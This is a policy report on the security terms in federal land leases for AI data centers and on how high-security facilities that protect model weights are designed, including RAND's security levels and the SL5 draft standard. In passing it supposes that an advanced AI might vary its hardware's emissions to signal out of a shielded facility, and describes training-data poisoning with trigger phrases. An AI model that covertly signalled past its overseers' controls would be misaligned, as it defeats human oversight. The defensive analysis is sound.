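A government that leases out its land can use the lease to ask tenants for things that no law requires. This could matter a good deal for AI, because Congress has not passed a general law requiring developers to protect their model weights. A company that would resist federal security rules on its own campus might accept them in exchange for a large site near power lines.

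Joe Biden's Executive Order 14141, of January 14, 2025, listed security and access terms for federal agencies to write into leases of federal land for AI data centers. Donald Trump's Executive Order 14318, of July 23, 2025, revoked that order and left nearly all the terms to the agencies. The conditions a tenant must accept now depend mostly on each agency's solicitation, which invites bids and sets out its conditions, and on the lease that follows.

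### What the January 2025 order would have required

Biden's order covered the use of Defense and Energy Department sites for data centers capable of training frontier AI models. Under the text in the Federal Register, security would have been part of the bid, the choice of a winner and the lease.

Each bidder would have had to propose security measures, including access rules for people and materials, and describe the frontier training it planned to do at the site. The government would have known from this plan what a site was for before it chose a tenant. Most of the firms that have since won sites would have struggled to write such a plan, because they build and finance data centers and had no AI developer signed up.

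The order listed 16 criteria for choosing winners but did not weight them. One was the strength of the bidder's security measures. Others included financing, labor standards and whether the bidder already had another federal site.

The lease terms went further. They would have required tenants to follow technical standards for the cyber, physical and supply-chain security of buildings, equipment, data and, explicitly, model weights. The requirement covered property kept on the premises and property involved in the work tenants did there. On a broad reading, it would have protected a model trained on federal land even after the developer copied it to other data centers, partly solving the problem that a guarded site protects only the copy inside it. A narrow reading would have limited the requirement to the site itself.

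The order left the security standards to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute, a small office that tests advanced models and that the Trump administration later renamed. They had to identify suitable existing standards and write new security guidelines for frontier training. Bids would have closed by about the end of April 2025, two months before the agencies had to finish the leasing terms, so companies would have bid without knowing what the security would cost.

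Tenants would also have signed a research and evaluation agreement with the AI Safety Institute to assess whether their models posed national security or other significant risks. The agreement would have covered any model that a company trained, ran or stored at the site, so a developer that put one copy of its main product there could have brought that product under the agreement. The agreement would not have let the government block a model's release.

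The investor term was similarly broad. Tenants would have had to report who was investing in the site and in the AI models running there, and to limit the role of any investor the Defense or Energy secretary objected to on national security grounds. Investors in the models could include an AI developer's shareholders, who may have no connection with the building.

Where procurement law allowed, tenants would also have given the government access to their models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates. They would have taken part in regular assessments of the models' implications for national security. The government would have had a right to buy access, but not to own the models or use them for free.

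Tenants would also have had to plan to offer small firms, on nondiscriminatory terms, any computing capacity they weren't using for frontier training or another commitment. This is in tension with the security terms, because every outside customer is another party with a legitimate connection to the building, and a duty not to discriminate makes it harder to turn away a customer that seems suspicious.

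Apart from the leases, the Defense Department had a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware at such sites, with penalties for violations. The regulations had to draw on the high-impact standards of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which certifies cloud services for government use. Those standards cover the most sensitive unclassified data. The Energy Department would have imposed much the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

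The secretaries had to include these lease terms only as far as they judged them consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. Biden's order called for solicitations by the end of March 2025, but the Energy Department had published only a request for information by the time Trump revoked the order. The department issued its first solicitation, for Idaho, on September 9, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. No agency appears to have signed a lease on those terms, so it is unknown whether an AI company would have accepted them.

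### What replaced it

Trump's order directs the Energy and Interior Departments to offer "appropriate authorizations" for data center sites after consulting industry, and to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get them. The order sets no security terms for that land. The military can lease land competitively, "subject to security and force protection considerations", according to the Federal Register. This wording doesn't commit the Defense Department to a particular standard and doesn't concern model weights.

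The order's one practical use of national security is to help projects qualify for support. A power plant, chip factory or other project that supplies AI data centers can count as a "qualifying project" if it "protects national security", even when it falls short of the order's thresholds of $500 million in spending and 100 megawatts of new demand. Data centers that add more than 100 megawatts qualify on size alone. Qualifying projects can get financial support and faster permits. Biden's order instead treated national security as a reason to require more of tenants.

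Agencies kept their power to set conditions after the old order was revoked, because that power comes from the leasing statutes. The Energy Department used it at Oak Ridge, and its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) shows in some detail which conditions it still wanted. The table compares those terms with the two orders.

| Subject | January 2025 order | July 2025 order | Oak Ridge solicitation, October 2025 |
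|---|---|---|---|
| Security plan from bidders | Yes, with rules on entry of people and materials | No | Yes, for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks |
| Security standards | Federal standards, covering model weights by name | None for Energy Department land; "security and force protection considerations" on bases | A plan based on "existing standards", refined after selection; nothing on model weights |
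| Testing of AI models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None | None |
| Foreign investors | Reporting, with limits where the secretaries object | None | Majority US ownership and control, with reviews throughout the lease |
| Government use of models | Access for national security at market rates or better | None | None |
| Computing for others | Plans to offer spare capacity to small firms | None | Tenant may offer computing to the department |
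| Hardware | Separate regulations, with penalties | None | Advance notice of certain equipment from countries of concern |

### The Oak Ridge terms

The department has since rejected the Oak Ridge proposals, so these terms bind no tenant. They still indicate what one part of the department thought a private data center on its land should accept after the revocation.

The strictest rules concern foreign ownership. A bidder had to be a company formed under US law, with majority domestic ownership and control and a place of business in the country. The department also excluded any "entity of concern", a legal category that includes companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations. Bidders had to describe any filing they planned with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States,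 the federal body that can review foreign purchases on security grounds.

The department would then review each project for "undue foreign influence", separately from its technical merits, and repeat the review throughout the lease. It could require a particular person or company to leave the project. If it found a serious risk that nobody could fix, it could end the lease, and the tenant could not appeal. Companies that handle classified work face a more formal test of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Oak Ridge review applied a similar test to companies that might never handle classified information.

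The solicitation also lists clauses that the department could add to the lease. These would require a tenant to give advance notice of new directors and board observers, including their citizenship. The tenant would also have to give advance notice of debts to lenders in countries of concern and of technology licenses sold there in the same field as the project. It would have to tell the department if it planned to use certain drones from such a country, machines running code written there, or internet-connected equipment made there, or if a company from such a country would have remote access to equipment after delivery.

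The equipment clauses address a real vulnerability in data centers. Cooling systems, batteries and power supplies often have controllers that the manufacturer can reach remotely for maintenance, and an intruder who controls the cooling can shut down a training run without touching a server. The clauses require notice rather than banning equipment, so the department would decide case by case. That is probably more workable than a complete ban on Chinese-built components, which the Army has resisted on its bases.

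Bidders also had to submit a security plan, but it had little influence on who would win. It was one of 17 parts of the "project plan", which the department ranked, along with the project description, as the least important of its five selection factors. The most important were the bidder's finances and what the government would get in return for the land. The department also considered a bidder's willingness to follow security requirements as part of a factor of middling weight, and it could exclude anyone whose proposal seemed too risky.

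The department expected to refine the security plan with the selected tenant, review it throughout the lease and require changes when new risks appeared. This is sensible for a lease that could run for decades, since nobody in 2025 can know how intruders will work in 2045. But it leaves the plan's content to negotiation between a department that wants data centers quickly and a tenant that is paying for the security.

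Many of the security terms protect the government from the tenant. The tenant could not build or do anything that harmed the security of the department's site or interfered with the department's work, and it might have to change its own operations to make room for new government facilities. The solicitation does not mention model weights or screening for the people who would work inside the data center.

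### Who would guard the perimeter

The Department of Energy said that the land at Oak Ridge had "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions". The 95-acre plot lies outside the laboratory's fence, and a state highway runs through it. The 150-acre plot has shared roads and borders a history museum that is open to visitors every day.

The tenant would have to put up a fence of a government-approved type at its own expense. The lease covers only the land unless the two sides negotiate government services, so the tenant would normally hire its own guards too. A developer worried about foreign intelligence services would get about as much physical protection there as on private land.

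Government staff could enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. Landlords normally have this right, especially when they are responsible for contaminated ground. It is awkward for a building designed to admit only people its operator has vetted, so a high-security tenant would want to agree in advance on who could come in and with what escort.

Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a procurement-search company's page of machine-written summaries of the Savannah River bidding documents, describes badge and access rules for entering the site. People working in the tenant's buildings would not need security clearances. The documents also discuss cybersecurity reviews of network connections. As at Oak Ridge, bidders had to be majority US-owned and pass a review for foreign influence.

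If the summaries are right, a tenant at Savannah River would be inside a perimeter that someone else already controls, so outsiders would find it harder to get near the building. Badge checks at the outer gate would do little to stop an employee of the AI company from copying its model weights, and even less to stop an intruder on the network.

Different offices ran the competitions for Idaho and Paducah, so the terms there may not match those at Oak Ridge or Savannah River.

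### Computing and power for the government

Bidders at Oak Ridge could choose to offer the government computing, and the department could decline it. The laboratory expected to need more secure computing from as early as October 2028, and the department invited bidders to discuss supplying some. The department could favor a project that gave the site access to computing, but it did not commit to buying any, and each project had to be viable without government money.

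Paying any of the rent in computing could also make a tenant ineligible for a federal loan covering up to 80 percent of eligible costs. The Energy Department's loan office generally can't guarantee loans to projects that rely on other federal support. Projects on federal land are exempt only if the tenant pays the full market rent in cash. A developer borrowing billions would therefore probably rather pay cash.

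By contrast, every lease in the Army's November 2026 offer would require the tenant to supply backup electricity, though not computing. The Army can state exactly how many days of electricity a base needs, but it would be harder to write a lease term that specified how much computing the government will want in 2040 and on what kind of chip.

### Subtenants, termination and foreign money

The AI developer in these projects is often a subtenant of the company that signs the lease. At Oak Ridge, the leaseholder needed the department's written approval to sublet, and the department could refuse for "any justifiable reason".

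This clause may give the department more influence over AI security than the security plan does. Officials could refuse to approve an AI company's sublease unless it agreed to protect model weights, but nothing in the solicitation commits them to doing so. According to Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals* page for Oak Ridge, which summarizes official answers to bidders, the only restriction on future tenants applied to foreign entities.

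The same page describes a draft lease for the 95-acre plot that would let the government end it in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changed. The draft also kept the government's rights of entry and security. Such a termination right worries lenders because the tenant cannot take the building with it. The solicitation required the tenant to remove its buildings when the lease ended, unless the government chose to keep them without paying.

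The requirement of majority domestic ownership looks firm at Oak Ridge but does not seem to apply at every site. SB Energy, the Japanese-owned company leasing the Energy Department's land at Portsmouth, would apparently not have met it. Brookfield, which the department chose for Paducah, has a Canadian parent.

Both cases show that the department can relax even its strictest published condition when it wants a project enough, so a bidder would be wrong to treat the Oak Ridge terms as settled policy. Neither case suggests a lapse in security, since Japan and Canada are allies and the department may have negotiated safeguards with both companies.

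### Duties from defense law

Some security requirements depend on the customer rather than the site. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI systems it acquires. A company that sells a model to the military could face those requirements wherever its data center is, while a tenant at Fort Bliss that sells nothing to the military probably would not.

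Representative Mills's proposal to bar Chinese-built components from data centers on bases would, if Congress enacted it, attach a duty to the land itself.

Otherwise, the July 2025 order's phrase "security and force protection considerations" leaves the Army to decide how much security to ask for and when. At Fort Bliss, the Army chose a plot before it had finished its security assessments. The order doesn't prohibit this, since the Army could still add conditions before signing a lease.

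### Strict terms or light ones

The case for strict terms starts with developers' incentive to spend less on security than the public would want. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the developer loses some revenue, but much of the harm falls on the targets of whatever the service then does with the model. The government can offer public land in exchange for stronger security. The stated policy in Biden's order, which included better security at the places where powerful AI is developed, stored and used, followed roughly this reasoning. The Center for a New American Security also wanted security to come first in choosing sites.

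Supporters of strict terms can also argue that the government has the most bargaining power before it signs a lease, and that a term left out then may be very hard to add later. According to Sweetspot, Oak Ridge leases would have run for 20 to 30 years plus renewals, and Savannah River leases for up to 50 years.

The Trump administration has put speed first. The Department of Energy planned to negotiate with the Oak Ridge bidders best suited to "rapidly developing AI data center capacity to meet commercial market needs", and hoped to finish within 90 days. Developers' wariness of land on military bases in 2025 suggests that investors also have reasons to prefer less demanding conditions.

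The best argument for light terms is that strict ones apply only to companies that choose federal land. If the conditions are expensive, a developer can avoid them by building on private land. The government would then have strict rules for empty sites, while the most capable models are trained on land where it has no lease. This is plausible, since most of the Portsmouth campus appears to be on private land already.

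How much these conditions matter depends on how much companies want the land. The evidence so far suggests that frontier developers don't want it much, even on light terms. Sweetspot lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among those at the Savannah River industry day in December 2025, but none of them has publicly committed to the site. The offer probably lacked power and a reliable schedule. Strict security terms would have made it slightly less attractive, but they would not have been the main obstacle. If local opposition keeps making private sites harder to find, federal land will become more valuable and the government will be able to ask more of developers.

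The conditions differ greatly in how much they demand of a developer. Reporting investors to the government takes lawyers' time. An agreement to let the government evaluate models would have changed little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed one with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Building a data center to withstand a state intelligence service demands much more, because it affects the layout, network, staffing and choice of suppliers, and the developer has to know about the requirement before construction starts.

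The Energy Department's current terms place a light burden on AI developers, but some of the terms it kept may deter investors more than several of those it dropped. A bank financing a data center can accept a model evaluation, but it will worry much more about a landlord that can end the lease over a foreign investor, with no appeal.

The government could drop most of the expensive conditions for a tenant that only runs older models, and apply them when a tenant wants to train frontier models. Biden's order made a similar distinction by covering only sites capable of frontier training. Because the leaseholder often signs before it has found an AI tenant, it would make sense to apply the conditions when the department approves the sublease. The department would have to publish them in advance so that the builder could design for them and the lender could price them.

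The department can still do so on some of its land. At Portsmouth, it is leasing the land in batches and can ask each time it leases a new one.

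## How a high-security data center is built and certified

An agency that wanted its lease to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service would need a standard for the tenant to build to and an inspector to check the result. The US government has both for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence and for cloud services that hold agencies' data, but not for data centers that train frontier models. Several groups are now writing a standard for these data centers, mostly by combining the older rules with a scale that RAND published in 2024.

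### RAND's five security levels

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers with different resources. They also proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
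|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

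An SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. It also has expertise years ahead of anything public, and can use access to foreign networks that its government has built up over decades.

The levels describe a result, but builders need instructions for reaching it. RAND recommended measures for each level. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls these measures preliminary benchmarks in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. No public body appears to certify that a company has reached a level, so a developer that claims SL3 is relying on its own assessment.

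RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* gives a similar five-level scale for protecting algorithmic secrets. The lower two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The upper two could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

### The existing standards and who approves what

The strictest American rules for buildings apply to SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), where people handle intelligence that could expose a source or a method of collection. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) has governed them since 2010. A company needs a government agency to sponsor its SCIF, and the agency usually does so because the company has a contract that involves this kind of intelligence. The agency's accrediting official approves the design and a plan for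 keeping the construction site secure, inspects the finished rooms and then accredits them. Other agencies can generally use the SCIF without repeating the inspection.

Cloud services go through a separate process, because a secure building does little good if intruders can reach its computers over a network.

| Standard | What it covers | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 | Rooms and buildings for compartmented intelligence | The sponsoring agency's accrediting official; the Defense Intelligence Agency for most military SCIFs |
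| Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05 | Design and construction of SCIFs and similar facilities on Defense Department projects | No separate certificate; the accrediting official still decides |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services for civilian agencies' most sensitive unclassified data | A federal agency, after an independent assessor tests the service |
| Impact Level 5 | Cloud services for the military's more sensitive unclassified data | The Defense Information Systems Agency |
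| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services for military data classified up to Secret | The Defense Information Systems Agency |

The Defense Department's Impact Level 6 cloud standard includes the controls in FedRAMP High, the top tier of the federal cloud program. Both draw on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department's impact levels don't cover Top Secret data, and the intelligence agencies approve the clouds that hold it.

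None of this is well suited to a company that trains its own commercial model. Its weights aren't classified, so no agency has an obvious reason to sponsor the building or send an inspector. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, found that most of the widely used security standards it reviewed were not designed for AI training. It recommended starting from the high-impact controls in SP 800-53 and adding requirements for AI clusters.

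The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called in July 2025 for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and a year later NIST published a draft for comment. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), lists threats to an AI data center's computers, storage and networks and suggests basic remedies. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. An inspector could not yet use it to pass or fail a site. NIST also scheduled a workshop for July 2026 with talks on an SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute (NIST, 2026).

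*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, is probably the most detailed public design for SL5. The task force is a nonprofit that began in March 2025, and its technical group has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data center operators. The draft adds instructions to SP 800-53 and borrows heavily from ICD 705. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and many details are still open.

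The SL5 draft replaces the government official who accredits a SCIF with the company's chief security officer or site security manager. The task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A security manager whose employer is racing its competitors will be under pressure to approve a building that is nearly ready. An agency that already owns the land could supply an outside inspector, though none of the Energy Department's published lease terms provide for one.

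### From the fence to the server rack

The SL5 design puts one secure area inside another. The inner area, called the Red Zone, is hardened and contains every machine with a network path to the protected model. The outer area has fences, controlled entrances and guarded grounds, to give guards a chance to notice intruders before they reach the Red Zone.

Alarms cover the Red Zone's entrances, and motion sensors cover its interior. Under ICD 705, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets inside are locked in approved containers, and within five minutes if they are not. A running model can't be locked in a container, so a data center would presumably need the five-minute response and guards on site or very close by.

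The Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier that also muffles sound. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and every duct, pipe and cable that passes through must leave the barrier intact. Builders could hide something in the walls, so the construction specifications for a SCIF in the United States call for American companies and workers, and a site security manager controls which people and materials enter.

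Electronic equipment also leaks information through faint radio signals and small changes in its power supply, and a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from either. The government calls both this problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. In the SL5 draft, builders line the Red Zone with radio shielding, smooth out its power supply and ban wireless devices. The racks that hold the most protected models get their own shielded enclosures, which would have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add an unusual reason for this shielding: an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. They have not settled whether every rack needs the full specification.

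Each entrance has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following another person inside. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including equipment suppliers' technicians, must be escorted continuously. Sensitive commands, such as copying weights, also require two people, so that one bribed or coerced employee can't act alone.

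Vetting is what a private company does least well. Under the draft, every employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's security clearance application, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months, with the top tier screened most often. Staff in the upper tiers must report foreign contacts and travel. But a company can check only what private employers may lawfully see, while government investigators can also search intelligence and police records. The task force says developers may need classified contracts or new laws to vet people well enough for SL5. Help with vetting may be the most useful thing a government could add, and it has little to do with who owns the land.

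The design requires an inventory of hardware suppliers, tests for counterfeits, and physical inspections that can include X-rays. Security staff also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example to check that the chips reject software without a valid digital signature. Some government programs for trusted chip factories are open only to companies with government contracts.

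### Getting data in and out

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet. The machines that work directly with the weights sit in smaller sections of the network called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Experiments, including those that AI models run, take place on the rest of the network. The task force's main intended user is a developer whose models do most of its research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a developer would earn more from its internal research than from selling access, which makes isolation easier to accept.

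The last defense against theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It works because a model's weights take up far more space than the text it produces. Copying a terabyte of weights would take 80 seconds over a data center link of 100 gigabits a second, but about three months over a link that hardware limits to one megabit a second, even if nobody noticed the theft. The slower link could still carry about 20,000 words of plain text every second, which is plenty for reading the model's answers.

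The draft leaves the speed open, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and how long a theft could go undetected. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse copy could also shrink the weights first, perhaps by half. Operators would therefore monitor how much data leaves and look for data hidden inside ordinary traffic.

A data diode controls a link more strictly by physically allowing data to travel in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that run only finished models and use diodes between strictly separated parts of the system. Prompts would enter by one path and answers would leave by another, so the operator could inspect each separately. The designers would also prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified. RAND accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical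 access make such a facility unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security and emergency response.

Training also requires large amounts of outside data, some of which may be malicious. An attacker could plant text that trains a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. In the SL5 design, outside data stays in a staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. The task force acknowledges that no current method reliably detects such attacks by a sophisticated adversary. An air gap therefore provides less protection than the term suggests for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

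Data sent between buildings passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Traffic from the enclaves also travels in hardened, alarmed conduits. Inside an enclave, the accelerators would encrypt what they send each other and decrypt data only within the chip. According to Irregular, a protected area of a processor can issue a cryptographic certificate of the code it is running, which lets an outside party check that the code won't leak the data.

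Today's chips only partly meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the server's main processor, and the manufacturers' security claims do not cover attackers with physical access.

### Why a gigawatt cluster fits the old standards badly

Most SCIFs are rooms or floors where people read documents and talk. An AI campus may have half a million accelerators in several large buildings, and much of the work inside is maintenance and cooling.

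Construction is hard to secure at this scale because it continues after the first models start running. At Portsmouth, thousands of construction workers would be on a campus with working AI systems for about four years after the first phase opens. Vetting all of them to SCIF standards would be slow, and probably impossible where electricians are already scarce. Separating the finished buildings from the construction site with a fence and guards is more practical, but the layout has to allow for it from the start.

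Liquid cooling requires openings in the shielding. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, describes AI facilities in *Integrated Design Principles* as concentrating power use and heat in a fairly small number of racks. Coolant pipes must therefore reach nearly every protected rack, and each pipe must pass through the walls without letting signals out. The SL5 Task Force has not settled how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression when several Red Zones share them.

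Hardware in the largest clusters also fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. If one accelerator in 20 needed replacing each year, a gigawatt site would replace about 70 a day. Two people from the top vetting tier would have to do each replacement or watch someone else do it. Any failed part that might still hold data would probably have to be destroyed on site, so the operator couldn't return it under warranty. Robots could do some of this work, but they would need vetting as equipment.

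The SL5 draft asks for several suppliers of each critical component where feasible, but only a few companies make suitable accelerators, and the most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have little leverage to demand changes from so few vendors. Many less prominent parts come from China. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends mapping those parts and moving their production to more trusted places.

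Ordinary network security relies on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves the network. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, too fast for ordinary inspection tools and over links where they can't be installed. Each server also has a controller that lets administrators restart it remotely and change its basic software, so an intruder who reaches the network linking those controllers could take over much of the cluster. Training software periodically saves a complete copy of the model, called a checkpoint, in case a failure interrupts the run. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, existing standards don't give enough guidance on protecting checkpoints.

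The rules may be hardest on researchers. Much AI research involves writing and running code interactively, which nobody can do inside a Weight Enclave. Every office with access to the network would need Red Zone construction, even one in San Francisco, hundreds or thousands of miles from the chips. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who usually can't get a government clearance, and the task force has no settled way to screen them.

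SL5 would also limit training across several sites, because each enclave must be in a single facility and no network may connect it to another. Anything too large for the slow outgoing link would travel encrypted on physical drives. The task force suggests that some training might still work if sites exchanged updates this way once a day, but calls the idea speculative. It is still asking whether strong enough encryption could make direct connections safe. If the rule stands, a developer that wants SL5 training will need most of its power in one place, which would make multi-gigawatt federal sites more attractive.

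### What secure construction costs

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much more time an SL5 data center would take to build than an ordinary one, or of how much it would cost. The published work agrees that security planning should start early. An IAPS report that draws on interviews with 21 security experts concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option, but gives no figures. *Data Center Security Principles*, from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, recommends involving security staff before a company acquires land or signs a lease, the reverse of the order the Army followed at Fort Bliss.

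A rough calculation suggests that late changes are so expensive because equipment loses value while it sits idle. Brookfield's plans for Paducah involve about $70 billion of chips and other equipment and about $30 billion for the data center and its power plant. *Special Compute Zones*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, spreads the cost of AI hardware over four years and puts electricity at only about 5 percent of the hardware's yearly cost. Over four years, the Paducah equipment would lose about $1.5 billion of value every month, whether or not anyone used it. If security added 10 percent to the cost of the buildings and power plant (an illustrative guess), it would cost $3 billion, about as much as the equipment would lose in two months.

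A developer that plans for security can order its chips to arrive when the building is ready, so a longer construction schedule costs it some revenue but wastes little hardware. A developer that adds shielding later has to empty and shut down rooms full of expensive chips. The Institute for Progress argues that competition discourages companies from accepting even the longer construction schedule. It proposes that the government offer faster permits and help with energy financing for clusters of at least five gigawatts, in return for commitments on security. It considers the terms in Biden's January 2025 order too weak.

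The SL5 Task Force's plan separates slow preparations from disruptive rules. It aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company would choose the layout, build the shielding and arrange suppliers now. It could wait to disconnect the network and require escorts until its models were dangerous enough to justify the disruption. This is probably the most realistic plan for a commercial developer, but six months is a long time if the developer recognizes the danger only after training a model.

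Chips may take the longest to change. Manufacturers have to include the security features before they send a final design to the factory, and the task force warns that customers can't influence those designs afterward. The accelerators for the first buildings at Portsmouth, due in 2028, are probably well into design already. Those buildings could therefore lack the chip-level protection that SL5 requires, even if their walls and guards are excellent.

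Facilities that only run finished models could be ready sooner than those that train them. RAND says its design relies on proven technology and could be built today, and it recommends starting on detailed plans and prototypes. A government could therefore run its most sensitive models at a small SL5 site years before a developer could train a model at that security level.

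## What a secured site protects against and what stays exposed

Guarded state land mainly protects against attackers who have to come to the building. A thief can often steal a developer's models without going near the building, and someone who only wants to stop a training run may not need to go inside. The table lists what a host site with a working perimeter could add against each kind of attack. The Oak Ridge plots have no perimeter, so they would get less protection.

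| Attack path | What guarded state land can add | What the operator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Physical entry | Outer fence, gate checks, armed guards | Hardened inner building, alarms, and people who respond to them |
| Sabotage of power or cooling | Distance from public roads, patrols | Spare equipment, controls with no outside connection |
| Drones and missiles | Airspace restrictions, perhaps government anti-drone teams | Screens, burial, backups elsewhere |
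| Remote hacking | Nothing | Isolated networks, control over what code runs |
| Insiders | Badge checks | Vetting, two-person rules, limits on copying |
| Tampered hardware | Vehicle searches | Supplier checks, testing |
| Theft of algorithmic secrets | Very little | Limits on who knows what |
| Weights at other data centers | Nothing | Equal protection everywhere, or fewer copies |
| Remote staff | Nothing | Secure offices, or no remote access |

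### Through the fence

A well-documented security failure at a guarded federal site happened in Oak Ridge, where the Energy Department later offered land for AI data centers. The Y-12 plant there processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer.

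The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how the guards responded. One officer silenced his alarm without looking outside. Another missed the activists when they appeared on his camera. Guards who heard hammering assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to drive over noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

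The walls kept the activists out, but the parts of the system that depend on people and upkeep failed. A camera covering the activists' route had been out of service for about six months. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the plant, had hired one contractor to run the cameras and alarms and another to supply the guards. Federal officials said they couldn't order repairs as long as the contractor had recorded the faults and arranged a substitute, such as sending an officer to look. Their favorable reports on the site relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

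A private data center on federal land would start with a similar split, with the host running the outer gate and the tenant running the alarms and probably the guards around its own building. The lease would have to settle who responds to an alarm, how fast, and who pays to fix a broken camera. The hammering is relevant too, because guards on a campus that keeps expanding for years will get used to strangers making noise at odd hours.

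After the break-in, the NNSA put the guards and the equipment at Y-12 under one contractor. By 2015 the plant had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but still hadn't met the agency's requirement to integrate its security systems, according to an audit quoted in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the watchdog group POGO.

These failures are public because a federal inspector investigated and published what he found. Private companies rarely publish investigations of their own security failures, so we can't judge from Y-12 whether state guards are worse than a company's own. A fence and armed guards would still make it much harder for a thief to walk out with a server.

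### Sabotage

Disabling a data center is easier than stealing from it. Damage to power distribution or cooling can stop it even if the servers are intact, as Mint's *Decoded* points out, and much of that equipment is outdoors.

A guarded site keeps strangers at a distance if it has enough space. At Fort Bliss, Escobar doubted that the buildings could be set far back from neighboring homes, because the data center and its power plant would fill most of the plot. She also cited recent attacks on American energy infrastructure. On-site generation reduces a campus's dependence on long power lines, which nobody can guard along their whole length. But a gas plant needs a pipeline, which also runs for miles outside the fence.

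### Drones and missiles

There appear to have been no confirmed physical attacks on commercial data centers in 2025, but there was a series of them in 2026. The journalist David Goldman called such attacks "unique to 2026".

On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune (2026) reported that AWS confirmed the damage the next day. The fire-suppression systems also caused water damage.

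AWS groups its data centers into availability zones (AZs) so that customers can keep running when one zone fails. In Bahrain a second zone went down in April, and the company said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." Most customers in Bahrain had moved by then because AWS had advised them to leave in March, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Some of those who stayed lost their data permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

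Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers in the fall. A Russian strike on September 23 destroyed one in Kyiv owned by the hosting company MiroHost. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers run by Yandex, Russia's leading technology company. Yandex confirmed a fire at its Sasovo site and suspended operations there, according to Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026). A strike on its 63-megawatt site at Kaluga disabled several modules, Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports. The Yandex sites held three supercomputers with Nvidia chips that Russia would struggle to replace. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI development.

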